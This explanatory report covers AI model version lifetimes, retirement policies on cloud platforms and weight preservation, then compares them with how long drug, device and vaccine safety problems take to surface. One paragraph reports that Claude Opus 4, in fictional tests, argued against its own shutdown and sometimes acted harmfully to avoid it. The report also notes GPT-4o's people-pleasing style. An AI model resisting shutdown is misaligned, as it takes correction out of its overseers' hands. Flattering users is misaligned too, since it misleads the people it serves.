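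### Do companies and apps behave differently?

The best evidence about established companies comes from Microsoft Azure, the cloud platform where many businesses buy OpenAI's models. Demirer and colleagues had daily records for individual firms from July 2023 to June 2025. The share of firms using each of Azure's two most popular models was roughly flat until OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, then fell immediately and steeply.

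That suggests larger companies can also move quickly, at least when a new model is a big improvement. But new customers who started with GPT-4o would have lowered the share of firms using the older models even if no existing customer had left. New customers alone are unlikely to have caused such a sudden drop, but they may have made it look steeper. The measure also counts firms, so it doesn't show how much work each firm moved.

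By mid-2025 about half of the firms using Azure's models used more than one in a given month, up from a quarter two years earlier. Most of them still did more than 90% of their work with a single model, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that these firms were mainly experimenting. A firm in the first weeks of a migration would look much the same, with most of its work on the old version and a few tests on the new one.

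OpenRouter's *Dinner is Served* acknowledges that customers who use several models may just be trying each new version, such as Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. It therefore counts users who spread their work across different model families instead. That number roughly doubled between January and May 2026, so more customers were already using another family they could turn to when a version disappointed them.

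No public dataset appears to count the firms that deliberately stay on a dated snapshot. The Azure and OpenRouter records can show that a firm still uses an old version, but not whether it chose to, is waiting for approval to change, or has forgotten about the program. The reason matters for predicting how long the traffic will last, because a company with a formal approval process may stay until the shutdown date, while a start-up with one engineer may switch within hours.

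An app's developer can move most users to a new version at once by changing the default model. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Opus 5 became the default for Claude Max, a paid plan, as soon as Anthropic released it in July 2026. Subscribers who never opened the model menu were switched automatically. If Anthropic also made Opus 5.5 the default on release, Opus 5 was their default for only 60 days. Some people go back to an older model while the menu still offers it, as GPT-4o's admirers did in ChatGPT, but they have to select it themselves.

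### How long is a usage life?

For this estimate, a version's usage life runs from its release until its weekly share falls to half its peak. That time has two parts:

$$\text{usage life} \approx \text{days until the successor} + \text{days for the share to halve afterwards}.$$

Recently, OpenAI's main versions have had successors after a median of 53 days, and Anthropic's Opus models after a median of 60 days. If the older version's share then takes three weeks to two months to halve, its usage life is about two and a half to four months. Sonnet models have had successors after 90 to 141 days, so on the same assumption their usage life is roughly four to six and a half months.

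The few models with usable dates fit these ranges, though most of the dates supply only limits:

| Version | Time from release to half of peak share |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, July snapshot | Less than about 101 days |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Less than about 123 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Probably more than 140 days |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Less than about 310 days |

Four months is a reasonable central estimate for a leading version on OpenRouter, with a plausible range of two to eight. The range is a judgement based on a handful of popular models, not a statistical confidence interval, and a specialised model with no direct successor could easily fall outside it.

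The estimate would be longer if it used each version's token count instead of its share of OpenRouter's traffic. Total traffic grew from a little over 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025 to about 8 trillion in June 2026, based on the monthly total in Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026). At that rate, traffic doubles about every two months, so a version whose own traffic stays level loses half its share in that time. GPT-5.6 Luna did lose most of its tokens, but Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 may have lost share mainly because total traffic grew.

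Much of the growth came from cheap Chinese models, which may have attracted work that nobody would have paid Claude or GPT prices for. Sacra estimates that these models went from about 2% of OpenRouter's usage in mid-2025 to more than half by June 2026. The 2% figure looks too low, since Aubakirova and colleagues found that Chinese open models averaged 13% of weekly tokens in the year to November 2025. Even from 13%, the rise was large enough to cut an American model's share nearly in half even if it lost no customers.

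Outside OpenRouter, the estimate could be too short or too long. Large companies that test and approve each version probably take longer than four months. App users who accept the default may get a new version every two months, with almost no overlap.

An analyst could get better figures for OpenRouter, which publishes daily token counts for its top 50 models and a combined count for all the others. These counts would give a version's exact share of tokens for every week it stayed in the top 50. Only OpenAI has the numbers for ChatGPT, and only Anthropic has them for the Claude app.

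## Why are old versions withdrawn, and what keeps some of them available?

Anthropic retires old models to free computing capacity for new ones. OpenAI said it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT because hardly anyone still chose it and the company wanted to concentrate on the models most people use. But a cloud provider can keep offering a version after its developer retires it. AWS, for example, set 27 November 2026 as the end date for Claude 3 Sonnet in its Canadian region, 16 months after Anthropic retired the model.

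### The cost of an idle model

Anthropic says it retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases". According to its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. OpenAI says only that it retires older models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones. Microsoft Azure seems to face the same shortage of capacity as Anthropic, because it offers new models last on its region-only services, "as older models retire and capacity is reallocated".

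An unpopular model still uses up capacity because it can answer quickly only if its weights are already in the memory of the chips that run it. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, fills 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least eight chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each, even if it gets only one request a day. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the eight cost about $210,000 a year. That comes to $5.76 per million tokens if the model handles 100 million tokens a day, but $576 if it handles only one million.

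The real cost is probably higher. A developer needs spare copies in case a machine fails, and engineers have to keep the old model working as the software around it changes. When chips are scarce, the developer also loses whatever it could have earned by running a newer model on them.

Retiring a busy model saves much less than its total running cost, because most of its users move to another model, which then needs more chips. The saving comes mainly from retiring models that few people use. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* doubted the cost argument because OpenAI had around a hundred models in its API. But many of those models are small or specialised and need fewer chips, and a company with more customers can more easily afford to keep many models available. OpenAI has since scheduled many of them for shutdown.

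### GPT-4o's two removals from ChatGPT

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, and OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some people had grown attached to GPT-4o, which was known for its people-pleasing style. OpenAI says some subscribers wanted more time to move creative work to another model and liked GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

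On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o again on 13 February, 15 days later. It said it had improved the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in response to the complaints, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Three days before the removal, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some people were trying to recreate the model themselves.

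The 0.1% figure means 100,000 people for every 100 million who use ChatGPT in a day. It is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't say whether the total includes users on the free plan, who could not choose GPT-4o after its return. If it does, and one user in twenty pays, then 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did. Subscribers also had to pick it from a menu, so the figure partly reflects OpenAI's decision to make newer models the default.

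Customers on the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans could still use GPT-4o inside custom GPTs (assistants set up for a particular task) until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Enterprise and Edu customers can also turn on selected older models for a limited time after a model change, as OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains. GPT-4o remains available longer in the API, where its last two main snapshots are due to shut down in January 2027.

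OpenAI moved old GPT-4o conversations to newer models. If someone began a conversation with GPT-4o in January and continued it in March, a different model wrote the later replies. Anyone investigating a harmful conversation from that period would need to know which model wrote each message.

### How the cloud companies' terms differ

The three largest cloud platforms set their own rules for how long a model stays available. The table compares Azure's general policy, Amazon's terms for models launched on Bedrock before 7 September 2026, and Google Cloud's terms for Gemini models as of May 2026.

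| | Azure | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Usually 18 months | At least 12 months | No fixed period |
| When customers learn the end date | At launch, with a reminder at least 60 days before the end | At least 6 months before the end | After Google releases the next stable version |
| When new customers lose access | 12 months after launch | When the notice period starts | One month before the end |
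| What happens at the end | Automatic upgrade or an error | An error | Usually an error |

Azure's policy is the easiest to plan around, because customers know the end date from the first day and Microsoft doesn't grant extensions. Models usually get 18 months, but in June 2026 Microsoft's schedule gave the recent models GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 only 12 months each. It listed 12 December 2026 as the end date for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has not yet deprecated on its own API.

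Google Cloud is more willing to change its retirement dates. In September 2026, it postponed the retirement of the image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image from 2 October 2026 to 15 March 2027.

Bedrock customers may have to pay more for a model before it is withdrawn, because its developer can raise the price after at least three months of the notice period. Amazon has different terms for models launched since 7 September 2026. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, most of them come with six months' notice, but some have only 45 days. GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's own terms, so Bedrock sets no separate minimum period for it.

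### One model, several end dates

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, had at least five end dates. The Google date comes from Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations*, and the Bedrock dates come from AWS.

| Platform | End date | Days after Anthropic's retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | 20 April 2026 | 0 |
| Google Cloud | 23 August 2026 | 125 |
| Bedrock, most regions | 10 September 2026 | 143 |
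| Bedrock, five regions including Mumbai and São Paulo | 13 November 2026 | 207 |
| Bedrock, Canada | 27 November 2026 | 221 |

A customer in Canada could therefore use the model for seven months longer than a customer of Anthropic's API. But customers in the last six regions didn't get the six months' notice that AWS promises. For those regions, AWS's list shows only 31 to 43 days between the start of the notice period and the end date.

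Cloud providers can also drop a model before its developer does. An earlier copy of AWS's *Model lifecycle* listed 31 May 2026 as the end date for Claude Opus 4, 15 days before Anthropic retired it. Under Azure's June schedule, GPT-5 would last 57 days longer than on OpenAI's API, but the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o would end 105 days sooner. Dates can also differ within one company. Microsoft lists GPT-4.1 on its US government cloud until 14 October 2027, exactly a year after the date for ordinary Azure customers.

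Customers with fine-tuned models have a stronger reason to compare platforms. Azure plans to run fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 until October 2027, nine months after OpenAI shuts them down.

Companies sometimes publish conflicting retirement dates. Anthropic says its own dates apply to Claude on Microsoft's platform, which would mean that Opus 4.1 was retired there on 5 August 2026, but Microsoft's June schedule listed 19 October. Anthropic operates the Claude service on that platform, so its date is the safer one to plan around.

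Even when Azure lists a later end date for an old model, a newer one may already be answering requests. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft automatically moved customers of two older GPT-4o snapshots on its Standard service to GPT-5.1. Customers can turn off these upgrades, but then their software stops working when the model retires. The consultancy Private DevOps says some teams do this to keep their test results comparable or to comply with internal rules about changes. The resulting error also keeps researchers from switching models without noticing, which can happen with Google's routing.

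### Access after retirement

A customer with enough money may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown. OpenAI offers dedicated computing capacity for this "in some cases" through its sales team. AWS also lets customers make private arrangements with a model's developer after the model's end date on Bedrock. A developer has much less reason to switch a model off if a customer pays for all the chips it runs on. A bank might pay $210,000 a year to avoid repeating a long approval process, but few university researchers could afford that.

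In November 2025 Anthropic went further than selling access and promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models that Anthropic uses heavily inside the company from then on. Anthropic calls this a "small and low-cost first step". Storing weights is cheap because even the imaginary trillion-weight model would fit on a drive that many people have at home.

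Anthropic also promised to interview models before retiring them, and to preserve the transcripts with its own analysis of how each model was used. It first tried this with the revised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it calls Sonnet 3.6. The model's responses included a request for more support for users attached to a particular version, and Anthropic published a support page for them. These records could help future researchers, but they don't allow researchers to ask a model new questions.

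In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic's promises as better than anything other AI companies had offered. But he argued that much more was needed, especially practical ways to give people some access to past models.

Anthropic has since done this for Claude 3 Opus. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the model will stay available to all paying users of the Claude app after its retirement in January 2026. Developers and researchers can apply for API access, which Anthropic says it intends to grant liberally. Anthropic chose this model partly because many users and researchers found its character unusually interesting.

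Anthropic made no such promise for its other models. In late 2026, the company still said it hoped to make past models publicly available again "at some point". A researcher who wants to retest Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, therefore has few options. Google Cloud's end date for the model was 11 May 2026, and the last date AWS listed was 13 November.

### Models with published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model for as long as they like. A researcher can repeat an experiment years later on the same weights, although different settings or software may affect the answers.

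But many people use these open-weight models through hosting companies, which also withdraw old models. On 30 September 2026, AWS started the notice period for 26 open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K2 Thinking. It is due to remove all of them from Bedrock on 30 March 2027.

Large open models are the hardest to keep using after hosts withdraw them. Two major hosts scheduled the withdrawal of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Microsoft for 13 June 2026 and AWS for 7 July. The model has 405 billion weights and, at one byte per weight, needs at least three of the chips in the earlier example. A research team could rent those for an afternoon, but running them all year for a small product would be expensive. The smallest Llama 3.1 model has 8 billion weights and can run on a good home computer.

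Open weights also have a drawback for safety. If someone finds a serious fault, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't stop people from using the old one or count how many still do.

### Should developers keep versions longer?

Researchers have a good case for keeping old versions available longer. To find out whether a new model gives worse medical advice than its predecessor, for example, they need to ask both models the same questions under the same conditions. Anthropic agrees that researchers can still learn a lot from past models, especially by comparing them with newer ones.

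Businesses want stable products, and the recommended replacement doesn't always meet their needs. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, the developer of a family wellness app said the app's data had to be processed in Canada. The replacements Google recommended seemed to be available only through its global, US and EU services.

The main argument for withdrawing old models is the resources they use, and it is a strong one when computing capacity is scarce. Keeping ten old models for a few thousand users could mean slower service or lower usage limits for millions of others. Old models also take up engineers' time. OpenAI said that retiring GPT-4o would let it focus on improving the models most people use.

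Safety is a weaker argument for retiring every model on a schedule. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their newer models as safer, and GPT-4o's tendency to please users is a plausible example of a fault worth getting rid of. But newer models are not safer in every respect, and a developer can improve the filters around an old model without changing its weights. A company can also withdraw a single dangerous version early, and Microsoft reserves the right to do so for security or compliance problems.

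Retirement may also create a safety risk. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being shut down and replaced, and it sometimes took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other way to avoid shutdown. Anthropic hopes that preserving weights will make retirement less threatening to future models, and also preserves them as a precaution in case models have interests that matter morally. Both benefits are uncertain, but keeping the weights costs so little that even small benefits would justify it.

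A cheaper compromise would be to run retired models only occasionally. One commenter in the *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* discussion suggested restarting old models from time to time, and another thought that running one once a month would take very little computing power. In the earlier example, renting eight chips for one day a month would cost about $6,900 a year instead of $210,000. Researchers could submit their questions in advance and collect the answers after each run. This would work well for comparison studies, but not for products that need answers every day or for finding harms that appear only in ordinary use. The total cost could also be higher than the chip rental if engineers had to repair old software before each run.

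## How long do safety problems with drugs and devices take to appear?

When a new drug in the United States turns out to have a serious safety problem, regulators typically take their first public action about four years after approving it. For high-risk medical devices, the first recall typically comes after two or three years. Individual cases vary widely. US health agencies paused the use of a COVID-19 vaccine 45 days after authorising it, a shorter time than the shortest-lived stable Gemini model spent in service. Other products have stayed on sale for 30 years before safety problems ended their use.

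### Why trials miss some harms

Before selling a new drug, a company has to test it in clinical trials, often on a few thousand people. That is too few to reveal many rare harms. Suppose $n$ people take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm. The largest risk $p$ that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean result satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

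The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) using safety data from about 5,000 patients, according to Senate testimony by Kweder, then deputy director of the agency's Office of New Drugs. A harm that never appeared among those patients could still have affected about one user in 1,700. More than 80 million people eventually took Vioxx, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026), so a one-in-1,700 risk could have harmed about 48,000 of them.

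Trials are also short. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that the main studies of high-risk devices follow patients for a median of only six to nine months. Some harms take far longer to develop. *Halo and spillover effect illustrations for selected beneficial medical devices and drugs* recounts that surgeons in the 1970s and 1980s learned that the plastic sockets of artificial hips could disintegrate after about 15 years in the body, even though the same hips had performed well in checks at five and ten years.

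The people in a trial may also differ from those who use the product later. The FDA approved cisapride for night-time heartburn in adults, but many doctors prescribed it to infants with reflux, and 24 of those infants reportedly died (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002, *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*).

Sometimes a trial detects the harm, but the evidence is too weak to prevent approval or the regulator decides that the benefits outweigh the harm. Trials of the bowel drug alosetron found cases of ischaemic colitis, in which the bowel gets too little blood, before the FDA approved the drug in February 2000. It came off the market that November because of the same problem.

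### How harms come to light

Many safety investigations begin with a doctor or patient who suspects that a product caused harm. They can send the FDA an unsolicited report, known as a spontaneous report. These reports are cheap to collect and cover every product on sale, and they work best for harms so unusual that a doctor thinks of the drug at once. But Lasser and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 10% of adverse reactions reach MedWatch, the FDA's voluntary reporting system. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug without trouble. Heart attacks are especially easy to miss, because a doctor whose 75-year-old patient has one is unlikely to blame a painkiller.

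A registry solves part of this problem by recording everyone who has a certain procedure and what happens to them later. *Outcome of primary resurfacing hip replacement* reports that all Australian hospitals that replace joints send details of their operations to a national registry, whose staff compare them with separate health department data. Researchers can then see how many people received each model of implant and how many needed another operation. *How to Make Medical Device Registry Data Fit for Purpose* points out that registries matter most for new high-risk implants, many of which go on sale with little clinical evidence.

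Researchers can similarly use medical records and insurance claims to study the safety of drugs. They can count heart attacks among people who took a drug and people who didn't, even if no doctor suspected a link. But the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, people with bad arthritis may take more painkillers and also get less exercise.

Regulators can also require companies to run further studies as a condition of approval. The FDA approved 110 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells, such as antibodies) between 2009 and 2012, and required at least one further study for 97 of them, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. Lasser and colleagues complained that companies often failed to carry out such studies.

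Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) reviewed drug withdrawals worldwide in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*. They found that case reports were the best available evidence for 71% of withdrawals. That share fell from 85% for products launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched between 2000 and 2008, although the last group contained only 26 products.

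### Three clocks for drugs

The time a safety problem takes to appear can mean the time from approval to the first signal, from that signal to action, or from approval to action. These intervals can differ by years for the same drug, and most of the well-known studies measure only the last.

Lasser and colleagues studied all 548 new drugs, excluding biologics, that the FDA approved from 1975 to 1999. They searched 26 annual volumes of the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, a standard guide to prescription drugs, for new boxed warnings, which tell doctors about a risk of death or serious injury. They also recorded safety withdrawals. By 2000, 45 drugs had acquired at least one new boxed warning and 16 had left the market, including five that had already acquired a warning. Using the Kaplan–Meier method to allow for the drugs' different ages, they estimated a 20% chance that a new drug would acquire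 a boxed warning or be withdrawn for safety reasons within 25 years.

Half of the changes came within seven years of a drug's introduction, and half of the withdrawals came within two. Withdrawals may come sooner because the worst harms are easier to notice, or because doctors and patients will tolerate less risk from a drug whose value is not yet proven. *The seven year rule for safer prescribing*, written later by one of the study's authors, proposes waiting seven years before using most new drugs and notes that 94% of the withdrawals had happened by then.

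*Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) extended the list to 748 drugs approved up to 2009. The Hospitalist reports that half of the boxed warnings among these drugs appeared after 12 years or more on the market. Lasser and colleagues' figure of seven years includes withdrawals, which tend to come early, and the later study had another decade in which to find late warnings, so the difference doesn't show that detection got slower. According to the later study's abstract, there were 26.7 warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs approved after a 1992 law to speed up approvals, compared with 21.2 before it. The study could not establish that the law caused the increase.

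Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) included milder actions. They followed the 222 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Their abstract, which katheride reprints in *Hot Topics*, lists 123 safety events: 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications, which are public notices about a risk. These affected 71 products, or 32%. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval, and between 2.5 and 6.0 years after approval for half of the affected products. Psychiatric drugs had nearly four times as many events as other products, after adjusting for other differences.

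Counting less serious safety actions gives an even shorter time. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) also counted ordinary additions to the warnings section of a drug's label. It covered 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved quickly, on early evidence that they worked. Of these, 36 had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years, but only six received a new boxed warning. Safety actions were more common for drugs whose required follow-up trials included safety analyses (12 of 13) than for the rest (24 of 39). Perhaps companies find more problems when they look, or perhaps the FDA asks for more safety data about drugs it already considers risky.

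Onakpoya and colleagues measured all three intervals, but only for products that were eventually withdrawn. They compared each product's launch year with the year the harm was first reported in a publication and the year a country first withdrew the product. The table shows their results for the 286 products launched after 1960, beside those of the American studies.

| Products | Clock | Median |
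|---|---|---|
| 548 US drugs, 1975–1999 | Approval to new boxed warning or withdrawal | 7 years |
| The 16 of these withdrawn | Approval to withdrawal | Up to 2 years |
| 222 US drugs and biologics, 2001–2010 | Approval to first safety event | 4.2 years |
| 52 US cancer drugs, 2011–2020 | Approval to first safety action, including ordinary warnings | 2.2 years |
| 286 withdrawn products worldwide, launched after 1960 | Launch to first report | 4 years |
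| | First report to withdrawal | 3 years |
| | Launch to withdrawal | 10 years |

(The worldwide figures don't add up because the median of a total need not equal the sum of the medians of its parts.) Half of the products stayed on sale everywhere for at least three years after someone published a report of the harm. Many stayed on sale somewhere for much longer, since 39% of all 462 products in the review were withdrawn in only one country.

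Onakpoya and colleagues found that safety problems were first reported sooner for more recent products, and they credit better monitoring. Some of that improvement is an artefact, because their list ends in 2013, before problems that take longer to appear could emerge in the newest products. They found no consistent fall in the time from first report to withdrawal for products launched after 1960, even though the 2013 cutoff should have made that interval look shorter too.

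All of these figures describe drugs that ran into trouble, which most do not. About two-thirds of the products in Downing's study had no safety event, and withdrawals are rare. Canada, for instance, withdrew 22 of the 528 new drugs it approved from 1990 to 2009, according to *How safe are new drugs?*

### Devices: quick recalls and old products

Medical device recalls are more common than drug withdrawals, partly because a company can recall a device to repair it or correct its instructions without taking it off the market. The FDA classifies recalls for the most dangerous problems, which may cause serious injury or death, as class I.

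*Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) is the closest match to the drug studies. It followed 373 devices, such as heart pumps and cochlear implants, that received premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route to market, from 2008 to 2019. By the end of 2021, companies had recalled 97 of them at least once, and 20 had been in a class I recall. *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) is a similar study of 193 devices for treating patients. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* covers AI-enabled devices, most of them for radiology.

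| Devices | Share with a recall | Median time from approval to recall |
|---|---|---|
| 373 high-risk devices, approved 2008–2019 | 26.0% | 1.9 years |
| 193 high-risk treatment devices, approved 2014–2023 | 35.2% (serious recalls) | 2.6 years |
| 903 AI-enabled devices | 4.8% | 1.2 years |

According to Craven's report on the 193 devices, 72% of the recalls had causes that dated from before approval, most often the design, yet these faults took years to find.

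All three medians are probably too short, because they leave out devices that companies had not yet recalled. A count that starts with recalls instead of approvals gives a very different result. Citeline's *Paradoxical FDA Recalls Report Credits Industry Collaboration For Improved Quality* describes an internal FDA review in which most of the products recalled since 2010 had been on sale for more than five years. Both results can be true, because new devices may have a burst of early recalls while the far larger stock of older devices produces more recalls in total.

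Devices still need monitoring after they pass a strict review. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* estimates the chance of a recall within nine years at 32.0% for devices with premarket approval and 12.6% for moderate-risk devices that went through a less strict review. Devices that need premarket approval are more dangerous to begin with, so the difference doesn't mean that strict review makes devices worse.

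### Vioxx: a signal that could mean two things

Vioxx was one of a new class of painkillers that seemed less likely to cause stomach ulcers than older ones such as ibuprofen. The trials before its approval showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes.

| Date | Event | Months since approval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May 1999 | The FDA approves Vioxx | 0 |
| June 2000 | The FDA receives results from VIGOR, a trial with 8,000 patients | 13 |
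| February 2001 | FDA staff write two reviews of possible heart risks | 21 |
| April 2002 | The label gets information about heart attacks and strokes | 35 |
| August 2004 | An FDA scientist presents a study of insurance records at a conference | 63 |
| 30 September 2004 | Merck withdraws Vioxx worldwide | 64 |

The exact approval date and the 2001 reviews come from *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, and the June 2000 date from *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*

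The first strong signal appeared after only 13 months. In VIGOR, 0.5% of the patients taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. But VIGOR had no placebo group, because a placebo would have left people with rheumatoid arthritis without pain relief. The difference could therefore have arisen because Vioxx caused heart attacks or because naproxen prevented them. Many experts at first preferred the second explanation.

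Studies of medical records didn't settle the question either. Some found more heart attacks among Vioxx users, mainly at high doses, and others did not. A placebo-controlled trial designed to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon settled it. After 18 months, the patients taking Vioxx were having more heart attacks and strokes than those taking the placebo. Merck told the FDA on 28 September 2004 that it would withdraw the drug. The FDA had not required the withdrawal, according to its *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004).

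Whether the FDA should have acted sooner is still disputed. Kweder told the Senate that the agency had worked "actively and vigorously" and made sure the continuing trials monitored heart risks. Critics had wanted the FDA to demand a trial designed to test those risks. They had a strong point, because the decisive evidence came from a study designed for another purpose, more than four years after the first signal.

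Could medical records have given an earlier answer? Moslemzadeh and colleagues went back to the files of British family doctors and analysed them as if one, two, three, four or five years had passed since Vioxx went on sale. They used two methods:

- One compared 3,218 Vioxx users who had suffered a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar users who had not. The link became statistically significant after three years, when current users had a 46% higher rate than past users.
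- The other compared each patient's Vioxx use in the three months before the event with the same patient's use in earlier periods. The link became significant after two years.

The two-year point would have been May 2001, almost a year before the label change and more than three years before the withdrawal. The two-year result deserves some caution because every patient in the study started Vioxx before their heart attack or other event, so some of the earlier periods would have come before their first prescription. That alone would make Vioxx use look concentrated just before the event. The estimated rate was almost four times as high at two years but less than twice as high over the whole period, as one would expect from such a bias. The researchers also knew which drug and which harm to check. An analyst in 2001 would have had hundreds of other pairs of drugs and harms to examine, and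 some would have produced false alarms.

### The ASR hip: a fault that registries found

The Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) was an artificial hip made by DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson. Its metal surfaces rubbed together and shed tiny particles that could inflame the tissue around the joint. Blood tests later showed that some of the hips were failing in patients who felt no pain. *Living with a recalled implant* reports that about 93,000 people received an ASR between July 2003 and August 2010.

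The key measurement was the revision rate, the share of patients who need another operation to replace or remove the implant. Some hips of every kind need revision, so an individual surgeon would have struggled to spot the problem. *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty* reports that 10.9% of ASR resurfacing hips in the Australian registry had needed revision at five years, compared with 4% of other resurfacing hips. A surgeon who had fitted 50 ASR hips would expect five or six revisions in that time instead of two. But about one surgeon in twenty would see five or more revisions among 50 of the other resurfacing hips by chance. Among 1,000 patients, the expected numbers would be about 109 and 40, a gap far too large to be chance.

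The Australian registry had become fully national in 2002, a year before the ASR went on sale. It reported high revision rates in 2007 and again in 2008, and the registry for England and Wales followed in 2009, according to the history in *Framing the failure of medical implants*. DePuy recalled the ASR worldwide in August 2010. From launch to the first registry warning took about four years, and from that warning to the recall took about three more. (The review of long-term outcomes dates the registry's preliminary findings to 2005. If that is right, the signal came two years sooner and the response took two years longer.)

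Even a registry with perfect records has to wait for implants to fail. If most of the extra revisions happen between the second and fifth years, the registry can't detect them in the first year. But between 2007 and 2010, surgeons kept fitting a hip that one national registry had already identified as unusually likely to fail, so those years were not needed for the harm to develop.

### Two vaccines with fast answers

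On 31 August 1998, the FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine that protected infants against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea. In the trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants and one of about 4,600 unvaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. The difference could easily have been chance, but it gave doctors a reason to watch for the problem.

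By early July 1999, the US vaccine reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield. Twelve of these infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. That was not obviously too many. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and intussusception affects about 50 in every 100,000 infants a year without any vaccine, so chance alone would produce about

$$1{,}500{,}000 \times \frac{50}{100{,}000} \times \frac{1}{52} \approx 14$$

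cases in the week after a dose. But most cases never reach the reporting system, so 12 reports suggested that the true number was much higher. Early figures from Minnesota and from a Californian health insurer pointed the same way. On 16 July, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended postponing further use, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. Later studies put the risk at roughly one extra case for every 10,000 vaccinated infants.

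A safety problem with Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine appeared even sooner. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 27 February 2021. The FDA and the CDC recommended a pause 45 days later, on 13 April, after six women had developed blood clots in the veins that drain the brain, together with low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. The women had fallen ill between 6 and 13 days after vaccination. Americans had received about 6.8 million doses by the time of the pause.

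Clots in these veins are rare, and finding them together with low platelets is rarer still, because low platelets usually make people bleed. Doctors were also already looking for the combination, because European regulators had linked it to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology, weeks earlier. One person in Johnson & Johnson's own trial had developed such a clot after vaccination. The company paused the trial in October 2020 but resumed it when investigators found no clear link. A single case among about 22,000 vaccinated people was hard to interpret until others appeared.

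The pause lasted ten days, during which confirmed cases rose to 15. The agencies then allowed vaccination to resume with a warning, because they judged the benefits outweighed the risk. The FDA did not restrict the vaccine until May 2022, and did not end its authorisation until June 2023, at the company's request.

### What made the difference?

| Product | Harm | Usual delay after use | Launch to first strong signal | Launch to withdrawal |
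|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | Heart attack and stroke | Months or longer | 13 months | 64 months |
| ASR hip | Early failure of the joint | Years | About 4 years | 85 months |
| RotaShield | Blocked bowel | Days | 10 months | 13 months |
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine | Clots with low platelets | One to two weeks | 6 weeks | 27 months |

How easily a harm can be detected depends heavily on its background rate, meaning how often it happens anyway. Suppose a drug harms one user in 1,000. If nobody else ever suffers that harm, 3,000 users give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and a single unusual case can be enough to start an investigation. If one person in 1,000 would suffer it anyway, the drug doubles the rate, and a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Six cases of a very rare clot among 6.8 million people were enough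 to pause a vaccination programme, whereas nobody would have noticed six extra heart attacks.

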